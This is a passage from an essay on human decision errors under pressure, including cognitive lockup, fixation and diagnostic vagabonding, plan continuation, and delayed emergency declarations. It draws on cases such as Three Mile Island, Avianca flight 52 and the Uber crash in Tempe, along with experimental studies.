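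Time pressure also has benefits. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), a meta-analysis, found that high time pressure made negotiators more cooperative and more likely to reach agreement. The effect on their strategy was stronger when the deadline was near or the negotiation was simple. Pressure therefore seems to make people less likely to end without an agreement, but more likely to accept a poorer one.

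It is also unclear how much of the effect is motivational. *Determinants of task performance and invested effort* (2008), also a chapter of Roets's thesis, compared people who generally have a high need for closure with people whose need the experimenters had raised through time pressure or noise. The experimental pressure reduced both effort and performance, but the personality trait did not show the same pattern. The study's explanation is that noise and time pressure also use up mental capacity. A hurried operator may want to check further but be unable to keep the alternatives in mind.

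Kruglanski's group and a group led by Steven Neuberg also disagreed about whether the items on the questionnaire for this trait measure one thing or several. Roets argues for separating the need to decide from the ability to decide. If the items mix the two, a supervisor who decides quickly because they know the plant well could look like one who cannot bear uncertainty.

### Staying with the first fault

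Supervisors often have to decide whether to leave one problem for another. Cognitive lockup is the tendency to deal with faults one after another, staying with the first while a second develops. Mioch, Looije and Neerincx take this definition from a 1989 experiment by Neville Moray and Ilan Rotenberg, which they describe in *Developing a Model of Cognitive Lockup for User Interface Engineering* (2010). Participants supervised a simulated heating and hydraulic system with four subsystems. In one scenario, a second fault appeared before anyone could have dealt with the first, and participants were much slower to turn to it than to the first. Moray and Rotenberg attributed the delay to limited mental capacity.

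Jipp (2016) found a similar delay in *Reaction times to consecutive automation failures*. The 85 participants, who monitored automated aircraft functions, reacted more slowly to the second of two failures. According to EHS Today's *Multi-Tasking and Working Memory*, the displays resembled those of an Airbus A320, and the autopilot failed first, followed by an engine. Participants with better working memory and sustained attention reacted faster to both failures, and their advantage was greater for the second.

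This kind of delay is not in itself irrational, because anyone who can work on only one fault at a time will usually get to the second one later. An experiment can show a poor decision only if people have a better option and fail to take it.

Kerstholt and colleagues (1996) used a simulated ship in *The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making*. When another fault appeared, participants could stabilise a subsystem to gain more time for diagnosis. Most instead continued with the fault they were already investigating, although individual strategies varied widely. This is hard to explain as a response to a deadline, since stabilising the subsystem would have postponed the deadline.

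In Kerstholt and Passenier's *Fault management in supervisory control* (2000), 39 maritime students took longer to solve problems when some alarms were false, and they too tended to handle faults in sequence. The extra time may have been reasonable. An alarm that is often false has a likelihood ratio closer to 1, so an operator needs more readings to reach the same bound. But false alarms don't justify ignoring a second fault.

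### Capacity or a biased decision

Mioch and colleagues explain lockup by the effort of switching tasks. In their computer model of a pilot, a new task replaces the current one only if its priority is higher by a certain margin. The margin represents the effort of switching, and it grows when the current tasks take up more than about three quarters of the time available. Some margin is sensible, because a person who switches has to work out the new situation and later remember where the old task stood.

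Meij (2004), in *Sticking to plans*, used a simulation of firefighting on a ship to test whether lockup results from limited capacity or a biased decision. According to Mioch and colleagues, participants noticed the second fire but did not deal with it until they had put out the first. Making the diagnosis harder did not increase lockup, though it should have if people simply lacked the capacity to switch. Meij also found that participants would abandon the first fire only when the disadvantages of switching were disproportionately small.

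Schreuder and Mioch, in *The effect of time pressure and task completion* (2011), used the same kind of task with 46 people. Participants asked up to four yes-or-no questions to choose a treatment for a fire. They gained one point for putting out an ordinary fire and three for an urgent one, and lost the same number of points if they failed. The urgent fire broke out after the participant had asked either one or three questions about an ordinary fire. Participants did not know that anyone who put out the ordinary fire first would always lose the urgent one.

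Participants who asked three questions put out the ordinary fire first in 43% of scenarios, compared with 11% for those who asked only one. Time pressure made no significant difference. Feedback helped somewhat, as the overall rate fell from 34% the first time participants saw a scenario to 21% the second time.

Some of the participants who stayed may have been making a reasonable bet. Under high time pressure, someone who had nearly finished and then switched was sure to lose the ordinary fire and could score at most two points. Staying would earn four points if they saved both fires and lose them two if the urgent one burned down. On these figures, staying was the better bet for anyone who thought they had more than a two in three chance of saving both. The €20 prize for the highest score also encouraged risk.

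Under low time pressure, participants had 55 seconds for the ordinary fire. They could leave it, put out the urgent one, and return in time to save both, so staying offered no extra reward. Yet those who had nearly finished stayed about as often as under high pressure. This is stronger evidence of an irrational shift, but being close to finishing produced it, not a shortage of time. Some preference for finishing is still understandable, because answering one remaining question delays the response to the urgent fire less than answering several would.

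*The effect of task load on the occurrence of cognitive lockup* (2011), a study of 16 pilots in a realistic flight simulator, suggests that time pressure and a high number of tasks make lockup more likely. The ship-fire experiment found no such effect of time pressure, but it used different people and tasks, and Schreuder and Mioch limit their conclusion to fixed deadlines. They thought that deadlines which change as a situation develops might have other effects. Readers of Singh's 2025 review, *Failure to switch tasks due to cognitive lockup in airline pilots*, could easily miss the disagreement, because one passage cites the ship-fire experiment as showing that time pressure increases lockup and another correctly cites it as finding no such effect.

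Accidents are hard to classify for a related reason. In 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 worked on a landing gear problem while their aircraft gradually lost height and crashed. Schreuder and Mioch use the crash to illustrate lockup. Singh thinks it may be a better example of distraction, because the crew failed to notice the loss of height. If so, they never faced a choice between the two problems, and the delay came from overlooking evidence rather than from how they weighed it.

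### Plan continuation among pilots

Plan continuation means carrying on with a plan after conditions have changed enough to warrant a different one. On 25 September 2024, an Embraer 170 cleared to land on runway 10C at Chicago O'Hare landed on runway 10L. SKYbrary's *Plan Continuation Bias* notes that neither pilot had tuned the landing guidance equipment to either runway. FlightGlobal reports that the investigators thought task saturation and plan continuation bias had both probably affected the decision to continue. A crew affected by task saturation may not take in a warning at all, while a crew affected by plan continuation bias takes it in but gives it too little weight.

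In experiments, researchers can establish what the pilots knew. *A systematic narrative review of the involvement of executive functions* covers two studies by Mickaël Causse and colleagues in which 41.6% and 50% of pilots wrongly continued a landing in an unfavourable crosswind. In one, the pilots who continued had made more errors on a card-sorting test of mental flexibility. In the other, smaller study, persistent errors on the test did not significantly predict the decision. Neither study found a link between logical reasoning and the decision.

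A bound that falls as a deadline nears does not readily explain these landings. Breaking off a landing usually does far less harm than a crash, so a pilot should break off at a low probability of danger. As the runway gets closer and time for further checks runs out, the bound falls towards that probability, and the pilot should need less evidence of danger to abandon the landing.

Effort already spent may partly explain this. In *Effects of distance flown on pilot decision making in continued flight* (2024), 36 licensed pilots each made two simulated flights in which the weather or cloud became a hazard. They broke visual flight rules in 42% of the flights. In the coastal scenario, pilots who had already flown further were more likely to continue into bad weather.

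Distance already flown should affect the decision only if it changes the options ahead, for instance by making the way back longer. If those options were otherwise the same, this result shows an irrational shift, which again does not depend on time pressure. The pilots who continued also saw the risks differently and tolerated more risk. They tended to fly more often and be better qualified than the others, so some may have judged, perhaps correctly, that the flight was less dangerous for them.

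## Sticking to one diagnosis, jumping between many, and stalling

Operators can persist with a diagnosis much as pilots persist with a landing. In a 1990 chapter, Véronique De Keyser and David Woods called this fixation, the failure to revise an assessment as contrary evidence arrives. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) summarise the chapter in *Behind Human Error* and set two conditions for using the term. The behaviour must persist over time, and the people involved must have had opportunities to revise, meaning cues that could have led them to reconsider if noticed and properly interpreted.

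When people fixate on a diagnosis, their first assessment is usually sensible because it fits the partial evidence available at the time. Unlike premature closure, fixation can persist while people are still looking for evidence.

De Keyser and Woods described three patterns. In "this and nothing else", people hold to one strategy and may repeat the same action or recheck the same reading even though nothing improves. In "everything but that", they go through many hypotheses without considering the correct one, so their behaviour looks incoherent from outside. In "everything is O.K.", they explain away the signs of trouble. Anaesthetists have adopted the three patterns almost unchanged, as in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *On Reducing Fixation Errors*.

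However, explaining away a reading is often right. Woods and colleagues point out that false alarms are common in many systems, and that an operator has to discount some data that don't fit to make progress on a diagnosis.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost the water supply to its steam generators. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to let off the pressure. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A control panel light indicated that the electric power used to open the valve was off, and the operators assumed the valve had shut. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of cooling water escaped, more than a third of the system's capacity.

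Falling pressure suggested a leak, but the water level was rising in the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the coolant under pressure, which suggested that the system held too much water. The level was rising because water was flowing up into the tank towards the open relief valve. The operators trusted the level and cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost coolant. The pipe beyond the valve was also hot, as it would be if steam were escaping, but the valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, and the operators attributed the heat to that earlier leak.

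The leak ended after 2 hours and 22 minutes, when the operators closed a backup valve. One of them later testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, but he also testified that the crew did it because they could think of nothing else to try. The first account fits Woods and colleagues' finding that it usually takes someone with a fresh point of view to break a fixation, because the supervisor had not spent two hours acting on the belief that the leaking valve was shut.

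Woods and colleagues cite the Three Mile Island accident as an apparent case of fixation, but an earlier incident complicates this. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the two events began almost identically. The President's Commission on the 1979 accident found that the Davis-Besse operators had also interfered with the emergency pumps, apparently because they relied on the rising water level. They closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, and because the plant was running at only 9% power, there were no serious consequences.

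When two crews misread the same instruments in the same way, the cause is probably something they had in common. Devanney, in *A Little Background*, points to their training. On the simulator, pressure and water level always moved in the same direction. Instructors also drilled operators never to let the pressurizer fill completely, and the simulator stopped if they did. The operators therefore had good reason to worry about a high water level, but no experience of a leak causing it.

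So the first misreading looks more like a gap in knowledge than a fixation. Fixation better explains why the misreading lasted. Closing the backup valve was a quick way to test whether the relief valve was leaking, but the Three Mile Island crew took about seven times as long to close it as the Davis-Besse crew did. Even this is easier to say in hindsight, because the operators were used to signals that meant little. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit.

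A crew can also miss the cause of a problem and still handle it well. Woods and colleagues describe a heart operation in which a badly assembled infusion device let a blood pressure drug run freely into the patient. The doctors switched the device off when the pressure dropped, but this only cut its power, and the drug kept flowing. When they looked for the cause, they ruled out the device because it was off. Meanwhile they treated the low pressure with suitable drugs, and the patient came to no harm. They found the empty drug bag later.

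### Thirty-nine doctors and a blocked tube

An operator who keeps shifting attention may never form a coherent picture of the situation, but focusing on one thing for too long may mean missing evidence that the picture is wrong. Woods and colleagues wrote in 1994 that hardly anyone had studied how people manage this conflict. Jenny Rudolph studied it in her 2003 doctoral thesis, which provides the data for *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008).

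Rudolph observed 39 advanced trainees in anaesthesia during a simulated emergency. A computer-controlled mannequin represented a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix removed. Soon after the trainee took over, it became difficult to push air into the patient's lungs, and her blood oxygen began to fall. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too little muscle relaxant could each have explained this, but some of the evidence contradicted each of them. The actual cause was mucus that partly blocked the breathing tube, and treating anything else brought no lasting improvement.

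Rudolph tracked the diagnoses the doctors mentioned aloud and the treatments and tests they carried out, and went over the video with them afterwards. She then sorted the doctors into four modes. The figures below are averages per doctor, except in the first and last columns.

| Mode | Doctors | Diagnoses considered | Treatment steps per diagnosis | Times the favourite diagnosis came up | Solved the problem |
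|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Vagabonding | 17 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7 |

The fixated doctors did consider alternatives, nearly three each besides their favourite, but they kept returning to the favourite and tended to repeat the same treatment instead of moving on to the next step. *Doing System Dynamics Collaboratively w/Social Scientists*, by Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, includes a transcript that illustrates how this can happen. Thirteen minutes into the emergency, a doctor who had been treating the patient for bronchospasm (a tightening of the airways, as in asthma) said the patient was "just starting to turn the corner", although her oxygen saturation had just slipped from 89% to 88%.

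Diagnostic vagabonding is jumping from one plausible diagnosis to another without testing any of them thoroughly. It was the most common mode, and the doctors who fell into it considered more diagnoses than anyone else. The standard procedures for the most common diagnoses had about four steps, which served as both tests and treatments. The adaptive doctors completed most of these steps for a diagnosis, but the vagabonding doctors completed only one or two, so they dropped each diagnosis without learning whether it was right.

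Vagabonding and fixation are in one sense opposite errors, but both delay the right treatment. The fixated doctors stuck to one diagnosis, while the vagabonding doctors stayed busy without settling on any, and their extra deliberation produced little evidence that could have helped them choose.

### Stalling

The two stalled doctors could not form a diagnosis plausible enough to act on. Because they did not act, they generated no new evidence to help them form one later. Stalling differs from decision inertia, in which people keep deliberating although they already have what they need to choose. Two cases are too few to say much more about stalling, and Morrison and colleagues left it out of most of their analysis.

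Stalling can also be deliberate. After an explosion aboard the Apollo 13 spacecraft in 1970, flight controllers wanted to close a valve on one of its fuel cells. They had already closed the valve on another, and closing this one too would mean permanently giving up two-thirds of the power supply. Woods and colleagues quote an account in which the flight director, Glynn Lunney, repeatedly asked whether the oxygen pressure might be levelling off and whether his staff were sure. He agreed only after they had checked once more. Lunney later called this "stalling", but unlike the stalled doctors, he had a diagnosis and a plan, and he was using the delay to check them before an irreversible step.

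### A model of how the modes arise

Morrison and colleagues built a mathematical model to explain how doctors facing the same patient could end up in such different modes. It follows one doctor through three simultaneous processes: acting, interpreting the results, and developing an alternative.

The doctor always has a leading diagnosis and works through the steps for it. Let S be the share of those steps completed so far. Each minute, the doctor completes an eighth of what remains:

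rate of change of S = (1 − S) / 8

Acting produces cues. C represents what the cues objectively suggest about the leading diagnosis, from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right). It starts at P₀, the plausibility the diagnosis had when the doctor took it up, and moves towards the truth as the doctor completes the steps. T is 1 if the diagnosis is correct and 0 if it is not:

C = P₀ + S × (T − P₀)

The doctor does not take the cues at face value. The more plausible the leading diagnosis seems, the less weight W the doctor gives them. If P is its current plausibility, then

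W = (1 − P)^e

The exponent e measures how strongly belief affects interpretation. If it is 0, the doctor always gives the cues full weight. The doctor's reading of the evidence, N, is an average of what the cues suggest and complete confidence in the diagnosis:

N = W × C + (1 − W)

Plausibility then moves towards this reading, closing half of the gap per minute:

rate of change of P = (N − P) / 2

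These equations form a loop. A rise in plausibility lowers the weight on the cues, which makes the next reading more favourable and raises plausibility further. Morrison and colleagues call this self-fulfilling interpretation.

Meanwhile an alternative diagnosis gains plausibility, Q, starting from 0. It grows more slowly when the doctor is confident in the leading diagnosis:

rate of change of Q = (1 − Q) / 4 × the smaller of 1 and (2 − 2P)

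As soon as Q exceeds P, the alternative becomes the leading diagnosis. The doctor restarts its steps from the beginning, and another alternative begins to grow from zero.

### Three runs

In each run, the first three diagnoses are wrong, the fourth is right, and all later ones are wrong. The doctor starts each run with a plausibility of 0.5, and only e differs between runs.

With e at 0.5, the model reproduces the adaptive mode. The first diagnosis gains plausibility for almost three minutes, reaching about 0.58, because the doctor has completed few steps and interprets the sparse cues in its favor. Its plausibility then falls as contrary evidence builds up, and the alternative overtakes it shortly before the fourth minute. The next two diagnoses follow the same pattern but last a little longer. The correct diagnosis becomes the most plausible at about minute 15. The cues confirm it, self-fulfilling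 interpretation increases its lead, and the doctor completes the treatment.

Raising e to 1 produces fixation. The first diagnosis keeps gaining plausibility and reaches about 0.93 by minute 25, when the simulation ends. The alternative reaches only about 0.83 by then, so the doctor never moves on to the second diagnosis.

When e is 1, N − P equals C × (1 − P), which cannot be negative, so no evidence can lower the plausibility of the leading diagnosis. This run therefore shows how fixation unfolds once a doctor reads evidence this way, but it does not explain why a doctor would. The alternative keeps growing more plausible and could eventually overtake the leading diagnosis, but under these equations that would take about 50 minutes, far too long for a patient who cannot breathe.

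With e at 0.15, the doctor gives the cues nearly full weight. The doctor drops the first diagnosis after about two and a half minutes and reaches the correct one before minute eight, about twice as fast as in the adaptive run, but drops that one too between four and five minutes later. The correct diagnosis's plausibility was above 0.6 and still rising, but the doctor had completed less than half of its steps, and the alternative grew slightly faster than the confirming evidence. The doctor then goes through one wrong diagnosis after another.

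Acting faster can prevent this. Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2007), in *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking*, kept e at 0.15 and varied the time constant for taking steps, which is 8 minutes in the equation above, from 1 to 16 minutes. The doctor kept the correct diagnosis when the time constant was below about 7 minutes and rejected it when the time constant was longer. The weaker the effect of belief on interpretation, the faster the doctor had to act to keep the correct diagnosis. If alternatives also came to mind very quickly, only very rapid action helped.

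### Why a wider list can make things worse

Earlier writers on fixation generally recommended considering more alternatives. In the model, doing so protects a doctor who would otherwise stick to a wrong diagnosis, but it also leaves less time for evidence to confirm a correct one. Morrison and colleagues conclude that when the early evidence is ambiguous, "a little bit of fixation is essential" to keep someone on a course of action until enough evidence has come in. They warn that successful training against fixation could lead to vagabonding. They expect the risk to be greatest when the situation is urgent, information is slow to arrive, many explanations are plausible, and the person is inexperienced or the problem is new.

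The chemical plant operator with the rising temperature reading could make the same mistake. The operator suspects a blocked cooling line and sends a colleague to read the gauge on the vessel. Before the colleague arrives, the operator thinks of a failing pump and sends them there instead, then remembers a valve that stuck last winter and redirects them again. Each idea is reasonable, but after 15 minutes nobody has read the gauge. Asking this operator what else could be wrong would only add a fourth thing to check.

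However, the benefit of confidence depends on the model's assumption that the doctor tests only the leading diagnosis and stops as soon as another seems more plausible. Under that assumption, only confidence keeps a test going. A real doctor could decide to finish a test whichever diagnosis seems most likely at the moment. Morrison and colleagues mention that if something passes down the breathing tube, the tube is not blocked. That check is worth making when a blockage has a plausibility of 0.3, if the check is quick and a missed blockage could kill the patient. The vagabonding doctors may have lacked persistence in testing, which does not require a biased reading of the results.

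The bias is also useful in the model partly because it offsets another flaw. The alternative diagnosis becomes more plausible just because time passes and the problem remains, even while the evidence increasingly favours the leading diagnosis. A reasoner who updated by Bayes' rule would not make this mistake, and so would not need the bias to offset it. Morrison and colleagues rejected Bayesian updating as unrealistic for people with limited mental capacity. They may well be right, but then their result is advice for imperfect reasoners and does not show that discounting evidence is good in general.

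### How far the evidence goes

The data come from one study of trainees in one scenario. Rudolph derived the four modes from the doctors' behaviour and then compared the groups on much the same behaviour, such as how many diagnoses they considered, so the differences in those columns of the table are partly a product of the sorting. Success is more independent of the sorting, but it may be a cause as well as a result of the adaptive pattern. A doctor who recognises a blocked tube has a reason to go through all the steps for it and no reason to consider more diagnoses. The adaptive doctors may also have known more about blocked tubes. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* acknowledges that a doctor's knowledge probably affects how they process evidence, but the model does not include knowledge.

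Morrison and colleagues chose the model's settings to match this study, so its ability to reproduce the modes is weak evidence that it is correct. For example, the 8-minute constant for acting gave a good match with the number of steps and diagnoses in the 25-minute scenarios. The main results still held in several hundred further simulations, including some in which the correct diagnosis came earlier or later. This suggests they don't depend only on the particular order of diagnoses, but it cannot show that real doctors think this way.

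Other explanations fit the same data. Morrison and colleagues note that generating new diagnoses more slowly would also produce fixation. In an early version of the model, included in their presentation on the project, changing three different settings reproduced three of the modes. Fixated doctors began with too much confidence in a new diagnosis (0.75 instead of 0.5), and vagabonding doctors had less than a third of the adaptive doctors' propensity to treat and test. In the published version, both groups act at the same pace as the adaptive doctors and differ only in how they interpret cues.

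A doctor who is slow to act needs different training from one who gives up on diagnoses too easily, but the data do not show which description is right. The model also does not let a doctor return to a rejected diagnosis, although the real doctors who vagabonded returned to their favourite several times.

The model applies only where people have to act to get new evidence. A supervisor often has to, for instance when closing one valve is the only way to find out whether another is leaking. But many readings reach a control room without anyone doing anything. In those cases, slow action is less likely to leave a correct diagnosis without supporting evidence, and the risk of vagabonding should be smaller.

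### Dörner's simulated worlds

Rudolph's term follows earlier work by the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, who saw something similar in people trying to find effective public policies. Dörner studies decisions by putting people in charge of computer-simulated worlds. Dörner and Güss (2022), in *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making*, used three: a chocolate company in Vienna with more than 1,000 variables, a tribe of semi-nomads in the Sahel, and an area threatened by wildfires. From watching individuals and teams, they listed 24 errors and traced them to emotion and motivation as well as faulty reasoning.

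Dörner and Güss's method reduces the problem of hindsight, because researchers can observe a decision before anyone knows the outcome. But they did not set out to measure how often each error occurs or who is most prone to it, so their work cannot show whether vagabonding is as common elsewhere as it was among Rudolph's doctors.

Dörner's "thematic vagabonding" is also slightly different from the error of Rudolph's doctors, who jumped between explanations of one problem. As Woods and colleagues explain it, a person loses track of several connected problems and jumps from one to another in an uncoordinated way. The opposite error Dörner describes, "encystment", likewise differs from a fixated doctor's clinging to one explanation. It means dealing with a small part of a complex problem in too much detail and neglecting the main parts.

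The distinction affects which remedy would help. Woods and colleagues describe a 1993 simulator study by Fischer, Orasanu and Montvalo in which the less effective flight crews traded one problem for another and did not prepare for what would come next. Each problem had a written procedure, but following the procedures was not enough because the problems interacted. A rule to finish one procedure before starting the next might have helped many of Rudolph's vagabonding doctors, but it could have led these crews into cognitive lockup, with a second fault getting worse while they dealt with the first.

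## Why people fail to declare when the evidence is sufficient

A supervisor can know enough to raise the alarm and still not raise it. A declaration is late if it comes after the first moment when no available check was worth the delay, or if it never comes.

Four failures can make a declaration late. A chemical plant operator may not notice that the temperature reading has risen. They may notice it but judge it too weak a sign to justify calling the emergency crew. They may decide the crew is needed but still not call, perhaps because they expect a colleague to do it. Or they may tell the shift manager that the reactor is "running a bit warm", and the manager may not realise that this is a request for help. A louder alarm could help with the first failure but not the last.

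### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car.

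The software identified a hazard requiring emergency action 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had programmed the system to delay braking for one second while it verified the hazard, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The person supervising the car had been looking down at a phone for most of the last six seconds, and braked only after the collision.

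The supervisor did not notice the signs. The Board concluded that an attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The software detected the signs from the start but did not treat them as sufficient until 1.2 seconds before the crash, and it gave no warning for the next second.

Some delay would have been justified. A car travelling at 44 mph needs about 28 metres to stop if it brakes hard on a dry road, and at that speed it covers 28 metres in about 1.4 seconds. The system therefore had roughly four seconds to check what the object was and still stop in time. It did not need to know whether the object was a vehicle or a bicycle before slowing down, because the car had to avoid hitting either one. By the time the one-second pause began, there was no time left to check. Braking hard at that moment would have roughly halved the impact speed, if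 the brakes had taken full effect at once.

### Avianca flight 52

On 25 January 1990, Avianca flight 52 from Colombia ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people aboard. Bad weather had delayed traffic into New York, and controllers had made the Boeing 707 circle on three occasions, for a total of 77 minutes. According to the Safety Board's 1991 report, the first officer told a controller at about 8.45 pm that they needed "priority", could hold for only about five more minutes, and could no longer reach Boston, their alternative airport. The next controllers to handle the flight learned about the five minutes but not about Boston, and they treated the aircraft as part of the normal queue.

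At about 9.23 pm, the crew abandoned their first attempt to land. The captain told the first officer to tell the controllers that they had an emergency. The first officer told the controllers that they would try again and that they were running out of fuel, but did not use the word "emergency". When the captain asked whether he had told them, the first officer said that he had. The engines failed about ten minutes later.

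In this case, the crew had noticed the signs by 8.45 pm at the latest. The first officer's words at that point could count as a declaration that the controllers did not understand. Boeing had advised crews with very little fuel to request priority handling, so he may have thought the word "priority" was enough, but to the controllers it did not mean an emergency. After the failed landing, the captain judged that there was an emergency, but nobody declared it in the standard terms. The Board included the crew's failure to communicate an emergency in the probable cause and listed the lack of standard terms for low fuel as a contributing factor.

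The crew could reasonably wait while they had enough fuel to reach Boston, because the queue might have moved and they had somewhere else to go. Once Boston was out of reach, they had to land at Kennedy, and no further check could change that. Even if they put the chance of failing to land at the first attempt at only 5%, the rule for choosing under uncertainty was to declare an emergency if a crash was more than 19 times as bad as needlessly delaying other flights, which it plainly was. By this reasoning, the declaration was already overdue at 8.46 pm, 48 minutes before the crash.

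### Commanders who keep deliberating

Emergency commanders sometimes see the danger and know they have to act, but still do not commit to a course of action. Power and Alison (2019), in *Decision inertia in critical incidents*, define decision inertia as the result of deliberating over the options when no further useful information is available. The commander alternates between assessing the situation, generating options and evaluating them until it is too late to act. A commander in this state is working hard and knows that the incident will get worse if nobody decides, unlike someone avoiding a decision, who stops thinking about it.

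People are especially likely to delay declaring when every option looks bad. In Lancaster University's *Why dithering politicians are like donkeys*, Power explains that one option is bad and the other worse, but doing nothing is worst of all. For *Redundant Deliberation about Negative Consequences*, Power and Alison interviewed 31 British police, fire and ambulance commanders, each with at least 15 years' service, about a difficult decision from their careers. The commanders wanted to save lives but also to prevent further harm. For example, sending a crew into a damaged building might rescue casualties or injure the crew, and the commanders imagined bad consequences whether they sent the crew in or held it back. Some of these consequences, such as having to defend the decision in court, would come long after the incident. The commanders also said that experience and a sense of responsibility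 helped them overcome their hesitation. Because the researchers asked for especially challenging decisions that would be very hard to reverse, the interviews show what such hesitation is like but not how common it is.

Alison, Power and colleagues (2015), in *Decision inertia*, looked for this inertia in a two-day exercise with 194 experienced responders from 14 agencies. In the scenario, two aircraft collided above a city airport, and one fell on a block of flats and the other on a power station. Each agency had its own room, and senior commanders from all the agencies shared another. Participants sent messages through a central control room and marked each one as seeking information, making a decision or taking an action. The researchers then coded whether each message concerned the sender's own agency or another one.

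On average, each agency sent about 56 messages seeking information, 30 about decisions and 16 about actions. Five experts who had not taken part identified six issues that the agencies needed to settle together. The researchers expected an issue to stall if it had no deadline, involved more than two agencies, or lacked clear direction from the senior commanders.

| Issue | Deadline | More than two agencies | Clear direction | Messages between agencies |
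|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing resources | No | Yes | No | 19% |
| Sorting casualties | No | Yes | No | 42% |
| Failure of radio channels | Yes | Yes | No | 50% |
| Evacuation from possibly toxic smoke | Yes | Yes | No | 60% |
| Place to receive survivors | No | No | Yes | 59% |
| Handing control to the local authority | No | No | Yes | 78% |

The agencies focused most on their own affairs when dealing with the two issues that had all three obstacles, mostly asking about their own supplies and casualty figures. But the correlation between the number of obstacles and the number of messages between agencies was not statistically significant (r = −0.54, p = 0.27), which is unsurprising with only six issues.

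The table also gives little support to the idea that a missing deadline alone causes inertia. The two issues where the agencies focused most on action had no deadline. Both had clear direction, but they were also the only issues that involved just two agencies, so the exercise cannot show which of these helped. The evacuation is the issue closest to a late declaration. It had a deadline, and most of the messages about it went between agencies, yet the senior commanders asked for updates on the smoke and set no goal.

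A bigger difficulty is that the researchers did not measure inertia directly. Their definition requires a commander to be deliberating with little or no chance of learning anything useful. The message logs record requests for information, but not whether the answers could have changed a decision. A fire officer who asks how much foam is in reserve may need to know before promising any to others. Alison and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have seen the message system mainly as a way to ask questions. The figures also describe messages between organisations, whereas decision inertia is a theory about how a person thinks. *Group processes and interoperability* makes the related criticism that the wider field mostly studies individual commanders, although emergency response depends on groups.

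Power and Alison (2016) did record when people decided. In *Joint Decision Making in the Real-World*, 50 commanders in 13 teams faced the same simulated shooting at a railway station. Teams that mostly shared goals, such as treating patients or stopping the gunmen, logged decisions faster than other teams at the beginning but more slowly once the incident became complicated. The commanders believed that their agencies had consistent goals, but police officers gave priority to stopping the threat, ambulance commanders to reaching casualties and fire commanders to the safety of responders. The teams that were slower later may have discovered this disagreement only when it affected their decisions. The recorded times do not show whether a slow decision was due to inertia or to justified waiting, such as time spent on a useful check.

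Experiments with individuals have other limits. Shortland, McCusker and colleagues (2023), in *Avoidant authority*, gave 234 US soldiers a series of choices between two bad options, one that advanced the task and one that avoided harming others by not acting. They report that soldiers who felt more powerful found the choices harder and leaned more towards the avoidant option, but that the rank assigned to them in the experiment had no significant effect on which option they chose or how long they took. The soldiers also had to pick one option, so the experiment could show avoidance but not whether someone would put off choosing indefinitely.

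In *Virtue, Choice, and Storytelling* (May, Palace and colleagues, 2025), participants in an immersive simulation could save an injured woman or try to rescue four hostages from a suicide bomber. Those told beforehand that it is not always possible to save everyone, and that saving only a few is acceptable, reported less inertia than the others. This fits the idea that people stall because they are looking for an option without losses. But the message also contained a hint about which choice to make, inertia was measured by questionnaire, and only six of the 119 participants reported experience with emergency decisions.

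People also differ in how readily they settle for an acceptable option. *Maximization delays decision-making in acute care nursing* (Tejeiro, Romero-Moreno and colleagues, 2024) tested 153 Spanish nurses on written cases that called for quick decisions, and found that the tendency to look for the best option delayed their choices. Searching for the best option makes sense if a better one may exist and there is time to find it, but when every option is bad and the situation is deteriorating, the search can do the most harm.

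Decision inertia can produce two of the four failures. A commander who keeps reassessing whether the smoke is toxic has not yet judged the evidence sufficient. Another commander may judge the evidence sufficient to call the smoke toxic, but still not say so while comparing evacuation with telling people to stay indoors. More information about the smoke might help the first commander but not the second.

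### Omission bias

Omission bias is the tendency to treat harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. It can raise the amount of evidence a person demands before declaring. The plant operator's threshold was 0.1 because a missed blockage was nine times as bad as a false alarm. If the operator gives the harm of a false alarm three times the weight because their own announcement would cause it, the threshold rises to 3 / (3 + 9) = 0.25, and a one-in-five chance of a blockage is no longer enough for them to declare.

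The best-known evidence comes from hypothetical decisions about vaccines. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked 53 students about a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it but can itself be fatal. The students gave the highest vaccine death rate at which the government should make vaccination compulsory. Anyone who wanted only to minimise deaths would have accepted up to 9 in 10,000. Only 9% of the students did, and 23% would accept no deaths at all. When told that the vaccine would kill only children who would otherwise have died of the disease, 47% accepted the maximum.

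Some students objected to compulsion, a reason for caution unrelated to omission bias. But in a second experiment, students deciding about an imaginary child of their own accepted an average of only 5.5 deaths in 10,000.

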